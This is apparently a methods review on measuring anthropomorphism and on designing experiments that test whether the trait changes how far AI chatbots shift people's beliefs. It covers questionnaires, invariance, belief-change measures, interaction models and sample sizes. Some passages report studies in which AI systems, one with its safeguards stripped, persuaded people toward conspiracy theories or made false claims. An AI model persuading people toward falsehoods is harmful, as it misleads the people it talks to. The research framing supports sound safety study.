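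Two weeks later, adults' scores on a longer 13-item version agreed with their first scores at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Children's scores on the six-item version agreed at 0.60. The scale also correlated at 0.82 with an older anthropomorphism scale, but participants answered both while looking at the same cactus, so the correlation doesn't show whether people who see a mind in the cactus also see one elsewhere. If a researcher replaced the cactus with ChatGPT, the SOAS would measure perceived mind in ChatGPT rather than a trait.

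Severson and Lemm developed a child form of the IDAQ in *Kids See Human Too*. It has 12 questions in simpler language, four about animals and eight about technology and nature. For example, "Does a robot know what it is?" replaces the question about a robot's consciousness. Children first answer yes or no with a thumb up or down. A no scores 0, and a child who says yes then picks "a little bit" (1), "a medium amount" (2) or "a lot" (3).

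*Imagining Others' Minds* tested 90 children and found an alpha of 0.85 for the technology and nature questions and 0.71 for the animal questions. Average animal scores rose from 1.26 at age five to 1.90 at age nine, while technology and nature scores did not change significantly. A single total would hide this difference. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database (2025) note that Severson and Lemm explained little about how they reworded the adult questions. David and colleagues doubt that young children understand what it would mean for the ocean to know what it is, so some questions may still be too hard.

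### Comparing scores between groups

Average scores differ between groups, though not consistently. In Dacey and Coane's first experiment, younger adults averaged 53 on the IDAQ and older adults 40. The two groups answered the control questions almost identically, so the younger adults weren't simply using higher numbers. But the age difference disappeared in a second experiment, which recruited new people online. The first experiment had compared students at one American college with local people of about 70, who differed in more than age. In some earlier research, anthropomorphism declined with age, but one study found that older people, especially older women, saw more human qualities in robots.

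Average scores also differ between countries. On the nine-question IDAQ, Weber and colleagues' German participants averaged 38.4 out of 90, compared with 34.3 for Canadians and 33.3 for Danes. The Germans answered a translation, while the Danes and Canadians answered in English. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, German speakers scored lower than English speakers, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

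To interpret any such gap, a researcher needs to know whether the questions work the same way in both groups, a property called *measurement invariance*. A simple model of one person's answer to question i is

answer = τᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

Here λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and τᵢ (the intercept) is the answer expected from someone whose trait is at zero. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions belong to the same factors in each group. The next also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the trait changes the expected answer to each question by the same amount in both groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts.

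Intercepts can differ between translations of a questionnaire. In English, people say that a computer "has a mind of its own" when it keeps crashing. Suppose this idiom adds 2 points to each of the three "mind of its own" questions on the full IDAQ, and that another language has no such idiom. English speakers would then score 6 points higher even if both groups anthropomorphized equally. If English speakers were also easier to persuade for an unrelated reason, pooling the two groups could make it look as if anthropomorphism made people easier to persuade.

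No published study seems to have tested the IDAQ for invariance across countries, languages or age groups. Weber and colleagues report a separate alpha for each country, but questions can be equally consistent in two countries and still have different intercepts. So the higher German scores could come from differences in the people or in the wording.

Clutterbuck and colleagues tested the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire for measurement invariance between 62 people with many autistic traits and 430 with fewer, and even the weakest form did not hold. The questionnaire may therefore not measure the same thing in both groups, which makes earlier findings that autistic people anthropomorphize more harder to interpret. However, the expected two-factor structure also fitted poorly in the whole sample, with a score of 0.80 on one standard index of fit, where researchers usually want more than 0.95.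 The problem may therefore lie with the questionnaire in general and have little to do with autism.

Clutterbuck and colleagues later developed a refined nine-item version, which still covers both childhood and adulthood. Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, used it with 685 Chinese adults and 145 adolescents, and report that it is closer to invariant across autistic traits than the 20-item original. It looks like a better choice than the original for a new study that needs questions about experience.

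### What else high scorers have in common

If high scorers are easier or harder to persuade, the cause might be something correlated with anthropomorphism. Researchers who know the correlates can decide what else to measure.

Xiao and colleagues' large replication found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. But David and colleagues cite evidence of a link among autistic people and people with hoarding problems, so loneliness may matter more in some groups than in the general population.

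A second candidate is *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, since people who are good at reading human minds might extend the skill to everything else. Hortensius and colleagues found no relationship between the IDAQ and performance on stories about characters with false beliefs. They also scanned the brains of 108 people watching *Partly Cloudy* and found no consistent relationship between IDAQ scores and activity in regions involved in theory of mind, but the brain results were too imprecise to rule a relationship in or out. At present, there is no good reason to treat a high IDAQ score as a sign of social skill or of a lack of it.

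Anthropomorphism is more firmly linked to *teleological belief*, the belief that natural things exist or happen for a purpose. Roberts and colleagues asked people whether statements such as "Rocks roll downhill in order to come to rest at the bottom" were true. People who scored high on either anthropomorphism questionnaire accepted more of these statements, and this held after accounting for belief in God and for how well they resisted tempting wrong answers on reasoning puzzles.

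Of the correlates of anthropomorphism, conspiracy belief could cause the most trouble in persuasion research. *Intention Seekers* cites two studies that found a modest positive association between anthropomorphism and belief in conspiracy theories, perhaps because both involve seeing intentions behind events. Many of the best-known AI persuasion experiments try to reduce conspiracy beliefs. If people who score high on anthropomorphism start out more convinced, their beliefs have more room to drop, and they could show larger shifts for that reason alone. Such studies have to account for participants' initial beliefs.

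Imagination may also affect scores. In *Imagining Others' Minds*, children who had an invisible friend attributed more mind to technology and nature than children whose imaginary companion was a toy. Some people might score high because they enjoy imagining minds, without believing the minds are there. A person who treats a chatbot as a character in this way would not necessarily trust what it says about vaccines.

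Sex differences are less consistent. Women in Clutterbuck and colleagues' sample scored about 8 points (roughly a third of a standard deviation) higher than men on the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, but *Imagining Others’ Minds* found no difference between girls and boys.

### Measuring the mind someone sees in one AI

The quickest way to measure perceived mind is to ask a single question about how conscious the AI is. This suits a long survey, but researchers can't check the internal consistency of one question, and people mean different things by "conscious". The question also can't separate intelligence from experience, because Gray and colleagues found that consciousness is associated with both.

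The five-item Anthropomorphic Mental State Ratings are a slightly longer option. They ask people to rate a single target on each of the IDAQ's five capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. David and colleagues found a reliability of 0.97 when people used them to rate the cactus. A value this high suggests that people gave nearly the same answer to all five items, probably because most of them thought the cactus had no mind. When answers are this uniform, the ratings can't show whether someone sees intelligence without experience.

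To separate the dimensions, a researcher needs more questions about specific capacities. About 20 mental state ratings can cover remembering, planning and reasoning for one dimension and pain, fear and pleasure for the other, much as Gray and colleagues' 18 capacities did. The researcher can then average the ratings for each dimension. It is best to assign each rating to a dimension before seeing the data, since capacities such as consciousness could belong to either.

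Researchers who study robots often use the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and three colleagues published in 2009. Each item is a five-point scale between two opposites. The anthropomorphism items are fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. Other sections cover animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Researchers can use any section alone and average its items.

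*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* distinguishes physical anthropomorphism, which depends on how human something looks, from mental anthropomorphism, which means attributing a mind to it. The Godspeed anthropomorphism section mixes the two. Only its consciousness item is clearly about a mind, and its movement item makes no sense for a text-only chatbot. The perceived intelligence section transfers more easily, because people can judge any chatbot as ignorant or knowledgeable, foolish or sensible. Godspeed has no section on the capacity to feel, so researchers cannot use it to test whether attributing feelings to an AI has a different effect from attributing intelligence. When asked whether the questionnaire suits research on ChatGPT, Bartneck advised trying it.

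### Traits that are easy to confuse with anthropomorphism

People can trust an AI without seeing a mind in it, just as they trust a calculator. The Trust-in-LLMs Index (TILLMI) measures trust in language models directly. It may well predict persuasion better than the IDAQ does, because trust is much closer to accepting an AI's advice than anthropomorphism is. But for the same reason it explains less, since finding that people who trust chatbots also believe them doesn't show where that trust comes from.

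Measuring *need for cognition*, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is also useful. On Epley and colleagues' account, people who enjoy thinking hard should anthropomorphize less. These people may also examine arguments more closely, so researchers who measure only anthropomorphism could mistake an effect of careful thinking for an effect of anthropomorphism.

Dependency on AI is a third related concept. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire developed with 526 people in the UK. Six items measure *instrumental dependency*, which means relying on a language model for decisions and mental work. The other six measure *relationship dependency*, which includes seeing the model as a companion or as sentient. People answer about the language model they use most, on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral midpoint.

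The relationship items overlap with perceived mind by design, which would partly explain any correlation between them and ratings of how conscious an AI is. The instrumental items are more useful as a contrast, since someone can hand every decision to a language model and still regard it as a tool. Yankouskaya and colleagues also excluded people who did not use language models, so the scale does not suit a study that needs scores for the whole population.

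Other dependency scales define the problem differently. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the diagnostic criteria for internet gaming disorder, including withdrawal and loss of control. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that applying addiction criteria risks treating ordinary, useful reliance as an illness.

### Matching the instrument to the question

No single questionnaire measures both a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize and the mind they see in a particular AI. A study of influence needs at least one measure of each, and researchers should measure the general tendency before participants talk to the AI.

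| Research question | Suitable instrument | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do adults with a general tendency to anthropomorphize respond differently to AI? | Full IDAQ with its control questions, scoring animals separately | It has no chatbot question and uses abstract wording. |
| Does the result survive plainer questions about experience? | Refined nine-item Anthropomorphism Questionnaire | It still relies partly on childhood memories. |
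| How does the trait vary among children of about five to nine? | Child form of the IDAQ | Animal and technology scores change differently with age. |
| How do children and adults differ in their view of one object? | SOAS | Its authors tested it on one cactus, and most adults scored near zero. |
| How much intelligence and how much experience does a person see in this AI? | About 20 ratings of separate mental capacities | The researcher must decide in advance how to group them. |
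| Does a person see any mind in this AI, when time is short? | Single consciousness rating | It mixes intelligence with experience. |
| How competent does this AI seem? | Godspeed perceived intelligence section | It leaves out the capacity to feel. |
| Is trust in language models the real predictor? | TILLMI | Trust is close to the outcome, so it explains little. |
| Is careful thinking the real predictor? | Need for cognition scale | It may be related to anthropomorphism as well as to persuasion. |
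| Do people who rely heavily on AI respond differently? | LLM-D12, scoring the two halves separately | It suits only people who already use language models, and its relationship half overlaps with perceived mind. |

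## Measuring belief change and testing for a moderator

A test of whether anthropomorphism moderates AI influence needs a trait score, a measure of how much the AI changed each participant's beliefs, and a control group. The measure of influence needs as much care as the trait questionnaire, because people's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, and a change the AI does cause may leave the person better informed. If the trait changes the AI's effect only slightly, detecting that difference takes thousands of participants.

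### Four measures of influence

Most persuasion experiments have participants rate their beliefs before and after the conversation. The belief shift is the persuaded group's average change minus that of a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. The control group is needed because ratings drift even without persuasion. The nutrition paper *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists expectations and measurement error among the things that can change a group's scores whether or not the treatment works.

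Some researchers report the average size of the change and ignore its direction. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots with 1,035 participants, reports an average absolute change of about 16 points. Such an average is hard to interpret without a comparison, because it includes random variation in people's ratings. If the AI had no influence and the changes in ratings varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average absolute change would still be about 8 points.

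The wording of the statement that people rate could also affect the measured change in belief. In *Just the Facts*, a language model turned each participant's conspiracy theory into a statement to rate, often including the evidence they had cited. A participant's rating could therefore fall because they gave up the evidence, even if they still believed the theory. But when the statement left the evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, so doubts about the cited evidence alone don't explain the drop.

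The *advice-taking rate*, or how often people switch to the AI's answer when they initially disagree with it, suits questions with right answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used sequences of 30 problems and AI assistants that were right about two-thirds of the time. It counted switching to a wrong answer as over-reliance and refusing to switch to a right one as under-reliance. These scores are coarse for individuals because each person disagrees with the AI on only a few problems. If someone disagrees with it on 12 problems and the AI is wrong on four of them, their over-reliance score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. People also change their answers when they reconsider, so this measure needs a control group that gets a second try without advice.

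A switch is all or nothing, whereas people often move part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a continuous alternative called *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a city has 40,000 residents, hears 80,000 from the AI and settles on 50,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25.

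Asking people whether the AI changed their mind is the easiest measure, but the worst one for this purpose. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations about feminism, asked participants how persuasive they had found the conversation. The 164 people in the control group had no conversation to rate, so there was no baseline for the answers. People who see a mind in a chatbot might also call it persuasive because they liked it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes because, in experiments it cites, an AI's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

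A delayed follow-up repeats the rating weeks or months later, when politeness and the mood of the conversation should have worn off. It also needs a control group. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study with about 50 participants, an index of movement toward the chatbot's position nearly doubled, from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index for the control conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

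### Persuadable or easily fooled

Changing your mind in response to a good argument is not a harm. A study that counts every shift as susceptibility will class people who learn from evidence with people who believe anything. Suppose an AI argues with Ana and Ben about many claims, half of them true and half false, and their beliefs move toward the AI's position by these average amounts:

| | Toward true claims | Toward false claims | Average shift | True minus false |
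|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |

Ana is much more persuadable than Ben. Ben is better at telling true claims from false ones, although he learns less from the true ones. If the experiment had used only false claims, Ben would look resistant, and nobody could tell whether he was discerning or stubborn.

The last column adapts a measure from Guay, Berinsky and colleagues' *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (2023). They recommend that researchers subtract people's average rating of false content from their average rating of true content to get what they call *discernment*, then look at the two ratings separately to see how each contributes to the difference. The subtraction treats a one-point move toward a falsehood as exactly as bad as a one-point move toward a truth is good. A researcher mainly worried about medical fraud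 might reasonably weight the two differently, and Guay and colleagues want researchers to state any such choice before the experiment.

Moderation by anthropomorphism needs to be tested separately for true claims and false claims. If people who score high on anthropomorphism shift further toward both, they are more persuadable in general and would also learn more from a truthful AI. The case for protecting them is much stronger if they shift further only toward false claims.

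Measuring shifts toward false claims requires letting an AI argue for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did so with 1,092 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, so participants on average moved about as far toward falsehood as toward truth. A second conversation then corrected the AI's false claims and left the misled group 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than when they started. An experiment like this should not go ahead without such a correction.

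An AI can also use false claims to argue for a true conclusion. Even when the AI was arguing against the theories, 11.8% of its checkable claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. So researchers should fact-check the AI's claims as well as the position it defends. On many policy questions neither side is false, so discernment between true and false conclusions doesn't apply.

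### What the interaction term measures

The test uses the interaction model introduced earlier:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃(T × A) + error

T is again 1 for the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control, and the researcher assigns it at random. Y is the change in a person's rating toward the AI's position, and A is now the trait score in standard deviations from the average. The AI's effect is therefore b₁ for someone with an average trait score and b₁ + b₃ for someone one standard deviation above average.

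A study without a control group can't separate b₂ from b₃, and the resulting mistake can go in either direction. Here are average changes in two invented studies:

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, control | 0 | 4 |
| Study 1, persuaded | 8 | 12 |
| Study 2, control | 4 | 0 |
| Study 2, persuaded | 8 | 8 |

In Study 1, the AI's effect was 8 points for everyone. High scorers changed more after the persuasive conversation because they drifted upward by 4 points whatever the conversation was about. In Study 2, the AI's effect was 4 points for low scorers and 8 for high scorers, but both groups changed by the same amount after the persuasive conversation. Someone who looked only at the persuaded groups would wrongly conclude that the trait doesn't matter.

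*Just the Facts* contains a real example of the first kind, with conspiracy topics in place of a trait. Among people who had received the AI's arguments, the drop in belief varied clearly from topic to topic. When the researchers compared treated people with controls, the differences between topics were no longer significant. Each topic had few participants, so some real variation could remain, but looking only at the treated group had made the evidence for it seem much stronger than it was.

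A control group doesn't help if the researcher then analyzes high and low scorers separately. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes the common mistake of claiming an interaction because the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. Suppose the AI moves high scorers by 5 points and low scorers by 4, each with a standard error of 2.4. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the groups is 1 point with a standard error of 3.4, which is no evidence of moderation.

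A researcher can also ask how much people's responses vary before bringing in any trait. *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention*, written for nutrition and exercise research, estimates this from the spread of the changes in each group:

SD of true responses = √(SD² in treated group − SD² in control group)

If belief changes have a standard deviation of 16 points among persuaded people and 12 among controls, true responses have a standard deviation of about 10.6. A trait that adds 1.7 points per standard deviation would explain less than 3% of the variation in how people respond. The estimate of 10.6 assumes that a person's random drift is unrelated to their response. Only part of it comes from differences between people, because the AI will also argue better in some conversations than in others.

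### How many people it takes

The sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose half of N people get the persuasive conversation and the error in Y has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 2/√N. Because A also has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of b₃ is 2/√N too. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting b = 2.8 × 2/√N gives

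N = (5.6 / b)²

An average effect of 0.30 therefore needs about 350 people, and a moderation of 0.10 needs about 3,140. If belief changes have a standard deviation of, say, 16.7 points on a 100-point scale, the average effect is 5 points and the moderation is 1.7. Someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would shift by 6.7 points, and someone one standard deviation below by 3.3. Detecting this twofold difference between fairly ordinary people takes nine times as many participants as detecting the average effect.

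These figures hold only if the questionnaire measures the trait perfectly. With a reliability of r, the moderation per standard deviation of the observed score is multiplied by √r, so the required sample is divided by r. At a reliability of 0.80, it rises from 3,140 people to about 3,920. With the nine-question IDAQ, which has an alpha of 0.73, it rises to about 4,300.

The effect could easily be smaller than 0.10. If the trait works only through perceived mind, and adds 0.6 points to a belief shift because each link is weak, b₃ is about 0.036 and even a perfect questionnaire would need some 24,000 participants. Follow-ups also need large samples. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of the AI's effect remained after a month. A moderation of 0.10 that faded at the same rate would shrink to 0.04 and need about 20,000 participants. After five to ten months, with about 15% left,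 it would need well over 100,000. A long follow-up can show whether persuasion lasts, but it is poorly suited to detecting a moderator unless the trait strongly affects how fast the belief change fades.

Published advice on these sample sizes differs partly because the interaction is measured in different units. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman applies that rule to an interaction half the size of the main effect. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, says that an interaction half the size needs four times the sample and one a quarter of the size needs 16 times. Gelman's interaction is the whole difference between two groups. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the interaction is 10, half the average effect of 20. With a predictor coded −1 and +1, the same pattern is 20 plus or minus 5, so the interaction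 is 5, a quarter of the main effect. Both calculations then give 16 times the sample.

Small studies can miss real moderators and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 350 people, a true b₃ of 0.10 has about a 15% chance of reaching significance, and only estimates above 0.21 will be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be at least twice the true value. Such low power is common: *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that, across 159 studies, the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

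A null result from such a study is also weak evidence against moderation. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus document on randomized trials, recommends that researchers decide beforehand how large a moderating effect would have to be to matter, and calculate power for that size. If that size is 0.10 and the study had 350 participants, we should expect no significant moderation whether or not the trait matters.

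Researchers can gain power without recruiting more people. Measuring beliefs with several statements instead of one and adjusting for the initial rating removes much of the noise. Researchers can also have each person discuss several topics, with random assignment for each topic. In simulations from *Nothing wrong about change*, a paper on predicting who benefits from cognitive training, a larger sample mostly narrowed the uncertainty around an estimate. More reliable measures also moved the estimate further from zero, because measurement noise had made the effect look smaller than it was.

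### Recruiting only the top and bottom quarters

People with average trait scores contribute little information about the slope, so a researcher can give the questionnaire to a large pool and invite only the highest and lowest quarters to talk with the AI. A formula in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) implies that this raises the ratio of the effect to its standard error by a factor of about 1.36. The number of conversations needed is then divided by the square of that, about 1.86. To detect a moderation of 0.10 with a perfect questionnaire, a researcher would screen 3,380 people and test 1,690 of them, instead of testing 3,140. This saves participants time overall when the questionnaire takes three minutes and the conversation takes fifteen.

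The slope b₃ stays unbiased if the relationship is a straight line, but other figures can mislead. The top quarter averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom quarter as far below, so a b₃ of 0.10 produces a gap of 0.25 between the groups. A headline about that gap would be true of those two groups but exaggerate how much the trait matters in the population. Correlations are inflated too, and *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) warns against generalizing them or using them in meta-analyses.

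Nobody in the sample has a middling score, so the researcher can't check whether the relationship is linear. Very high and very low scores are also the most likely to move toward the average if people answer the questionnaire again. Preacher recommends analyzing each person's actual score instead of labeling everybody "high" or "low", and thinks the design may be best for pilot studies. For a full study, a better compromise is to invite some people from the middle of the range and more from the ends, then weight the results to match the population.

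### Five ways to get the wrong answer

Random assignment makes the persuaded and control groups alike, but researchers can't randomly assign anthropomorphism. High scorers may differ from low scorers in age, loneliness or experience with AI, and any of these could be the real moderator. Suppose each standard deviation of inexperience with AI increases the AI's effect by 0.20, and inexperience correlates at 0.30 with anthropomorphism. Each standard deviation of anthropomorphism will then appear to increase the effect by 0.06, even if anthropomorphism is not itself a moderator.

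Many researchers would respond by adding experience to the model as a control variable. On its own, this doesn't help. It adjusts for differences in drift between experienced and inexperienced people, while the false moderation of 0.06 stays where it was. The model also needs the product of treatment and experience:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃(T × A) + b₄E + b₅(T × E) + error

Here E is experience with AI. Age and loneliness need the same pair of terms. Imprecise measures and unmeasured variables will still leave some confounding. A safety team that wants to know which users an AI moves most can use a confounded b₃, because high scorers do shift further, whatever the reason. But someone who wants to protect people by making chatbots seem less human needs to know whether anthropomorphism causes the larger shift.

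A person who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. If people who score high on anthropomorphism start out closer to the AI's position, they will seem harder to persuade. If the AI is arguing against a conspiracy theory that they believe more strongly than low scorers do, they have more room to move down and will seem easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th, and they say that limited room on the scale may partly explain the difference.

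One remedy is to choose topics on which people start near the middle of the scale, as Costello and colleagues did by asking people for a theory they were uncertain about. Another is to randomly assign the AI to argue for or against a claim, so that people with the same starting belief have more room to move in one condition than in the other. Domingue et al. (2022) show that ordinary regression can produce spurious interactions when the outcome's scale doesn't fit the model's assumptions. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with a model built for a bounded scale, and distrusting b₃ if it disappears.

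*Extreme ratings drift back.* A person whose usual rating is 70 may answer 85 on a particular day. A study that admits only strong believers will recruit some people on such days, and their next rating will tend to be lower even if they never talk to an AI. If high scorers on the trait answer less consistently, they will fall back further and look more persuadable. A control group chosen by the same rule solves most of this problem, because the drift is the same in both groups and ends up in b₂. *Just the Facts* admitted only people at or above the midpoint, and belief fell by 1.4 points in its control group, compared with 14.6 in the persuaded group. Researchers can reduce the remaining noise by averaging two initial ratings.

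Testing many possible moderators makes a false positive more likely. If none of 14 unrelated traits moderates the AI's effect and each gets its own independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 51%. The IDAQ alone allows many tests, since a researcher can try the total score, the animal questions, the technology questions or each of the five capacities. In one experiment in *Just the Facts*, the AI's effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men, with a p-value of 0.003. The difference did not appear in the paper's other experiment or in two earlier ones.

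The best protection against false positives is to name one trait score and one outcome in advance and treat everything else as exploratory. When there are good reasons to test several moderators, a correction for multiple testing can limit their number. Hackenburg and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter threshold for the smallest ones, to limit the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Researchers should then test any surprising moderator in its own new sample before anyone bases a safeguard on it.

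*The relationship is curved.* According to *Interacting With Curves*, the false-positive rate for an interaction can reach 100% in realistic situations if the analysis assumes straight lines and the real relationships are curved. Random assignment gives a good deal of protection, because any curve in the relationship between the trait and drift is the same in both groups and does not create a false b₃. The risk is greater when neither variable is randomly assigned, for example when a researcher tests whether loneliness and anthropomorphism interact.

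Even with random assignment, the relationship between the trait and the AI's influence may be curved. Perhaps the AI moves people at both ends of the trait more than people in the middle, because low scorers don't bother to argue and high scorers trust it. A straight line fitted to that pattern could be flat, and the researcher would conclude that the trait makes no difference. Data Colada recommends generalized additive models, which estimate the shape of a relationship from the data instead of assuming it. These models need people from the whole range of the trait, so they don't work if the sample includes only the top and bottom quarters of scorers.

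### Adding a humanlike cue

A moderation by the trait leaves open whether the AI's humanlike manner has anything to do with it. To find out, a researcher can vary a cue at random as well. Let C be 1 if the AI has a warm voice, for example, and 0 if it has a plain one. Crossing C with T gives four groups: persuasive and warm, persuasive and plain, unrelated and warm, unrelated and plain. The full model is

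Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃(T × A) + b₄C + b₅(T × C) + b₆(C × A) + b₇(T × C × A) + error

A one-standard-deviation increase in the trait changes the AI's effect by b₃ when the voice is plain and by b₃ + b₇ when it is warm. If those changes are 0.05 and 0.15, b₇ is 0.10.

The sign of b₇ depends on the mechanism. If people apply social habits from human interaction to AI, and a warm voice triggers those habits more in people who readily see minds in nonhuman things, b₇ should be positive. If high scorers are already less guarded with any AI, warmth should increase its influence more for low scorers, making b₇ negative. b₇ should also be negative if high scorers see a warm AI as emotional and unreliable.

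This test needs a very large sample. It compares the moderation estimates from the two halves of the sample, and the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either. The standard error of b₇ is 4/√N, so the required N is (11.2/b₇)². Detecting a b₇ of 0.10 takes about 12,500 people, or 15,700 if the trait's reliability is 0.80.

A smaller study can answer a narrower question if the researcher is willing to assume that a warm voice doesn't change people's ratings when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. Everybody then has the persuasive conversation, and only the voice is randomized. The product of C and A tests whether warmth increases the AI's persuasiveness more for high scorers. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 3,140 people, a quarter of the number the full design needs. Randomizing the voice makes this comparison valid even though everybody has the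 persuasive conversation, but the study cannot measure how large the AI's effect is or how far the trait moderates it with a plain voice. With 955 participants, as in Boissin and colleagues' experiment on label and tone, a test of this kind could reliably detect only a difference of 0.18 or more.

In both versions, the two AIs must make the same arguments. A warm AI that uses half of each message for sympathy has less space for evidence, and high scorers might react to the missing evidence rather than the warmth. Prewritten arguments prevent this but make the conversation stiffer. The researcher should also check that the cue made people see more mind in the AI, and ask about this after the final belief rating so that the question doesn't affect the rating.

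## Stable traits as predictors of who is moved

No published experiment seems to have measured people's trait anthropomorphism first and then tested a persuasive AI against a control group. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether people accept an AI's answers, and in the largest of these the trait barely predicted acceptance. Trust in language models looks like a better predictor of influence, but the main study behind that claim relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds.

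### The original claim about influence

The idea that trait anthropomorphism predicts influence dates from the introduction of the IDAQ. In *Who Sees Human?*, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley report that a person's IDAQ score predicts how much moral concern they show for an agent, how much responsibility and trust they place in it, and how much social influence it has on them.

In psychology, "social influence" includes changing your mind after hearing an argument, but also going along with a group or giving more respectable answers because somebody seems to be watching. A robot with a face can influence people to behave better without changing what they believe. People can also trust a machine to fly a plane without wanting its opinion on tax policy. And in 2010, no machine could argue fluently with the public about vaccines. The claim makes it plausible that high scorers shift their beliefs more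 after talking to an AI, but it is not evidence that they do.

### Anthropomorphism and accepting an AI's answers

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, gave people the IDAQ before they used an AI and then recorded how they used its suggestions. They mainly wanted to know whether speakers of African American English or queer slang would rely more on an AI that talked the way they did. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, and analyzed the 399 and 406, respectively, who noticed that one of the two AIs was using the dialect.

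Participants watched two short videos designed to test attention and then answered hard questions about them, such as what color watch a woman was wearing. Each question came with the start of an AI's suggestion, such as a friendly phrase followed by "I would say it's". Participants chose either to use the AI's response or to answer on their own. Reliance was the share of questions on which they chose the AI. A language model had produced the suggestions in advance, so participants did not converse with it live.

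On average, people relied on the AI for about 70% of the questions. The correlation between IDAQ scores and reliance was 0.01 among speakers of African American English and −0.02 among speakers of queer slang. When Basoah and colleagues analyzed the standard-English AI and the dialect AI separately, the correlations were still between −0.04 and 0.02.

People who scored higher on the IDAQ didn't accept more of the AI's answers, but the scores predicted ratings of the AI slightly better. Of 16 correlations between IDAQ scores and participants' ratings, 13 were statistically significant, though all were small. Correlations with trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, and those with *social presence*, the sense of being connected with the system, ranged from 0.13 to 0.20.

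One possible reason is that some people give high numbers on any rating scale, a habit that would not affect a choice between two buttons. Another is that each link between the trait and reliance is weak. Among queer slang speakers using the slang AI, the IDAQ correlated with social presence at 0.19, and social presence correlated with reliance at 0.26. If the trait affected reliance only through social presence, we would expect a correlation between the two of about 0.19 × 0.26, or 0.05. For the other three combinations of group and AI, the same calculation gives 0.02 or 0.03. Correlations that small are very hard to distinguish from zero.

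Basoah and colleagues suggest that the situation mattered more than the trait, because the AI was recognizably automated and answering questions about a video gave participants little opportunity to see a mind in it. The AI's wording made some difference. Speakers of African American English relied on the standard-English AI for 72% of questions and on the dialect AI for 68%, and some said the dialect sounded like a joke or a stereotype. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also points to features of the AI. Across more than 2,000 interactions, the AI's warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what another person thinks or feels) predicted trust, closeness and every other outcome measured.

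The task was also very different from persuasion. Participants did not give their own answer first, so they had no stated belief for the AI to change. The scoring rules also encouraged them to rely on the AI. Using a correct suggestion gained points and using a wrong one lost them, while working out the answer alone did not affect the score, whether the answer was right or wrong. Under those rules, it makes sense to use the AI's suggestion whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, whether or not the AI seems to have feelings.

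Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, also collected IDAQ scores before showing people an AI's answers. They tested whether seeing ten answers to the same question at once would make people trust a language model less and see it as less human. It had no significant effect on either. One participant dismissed the output as "word salad", while another found it very lifelike because the answers varied.

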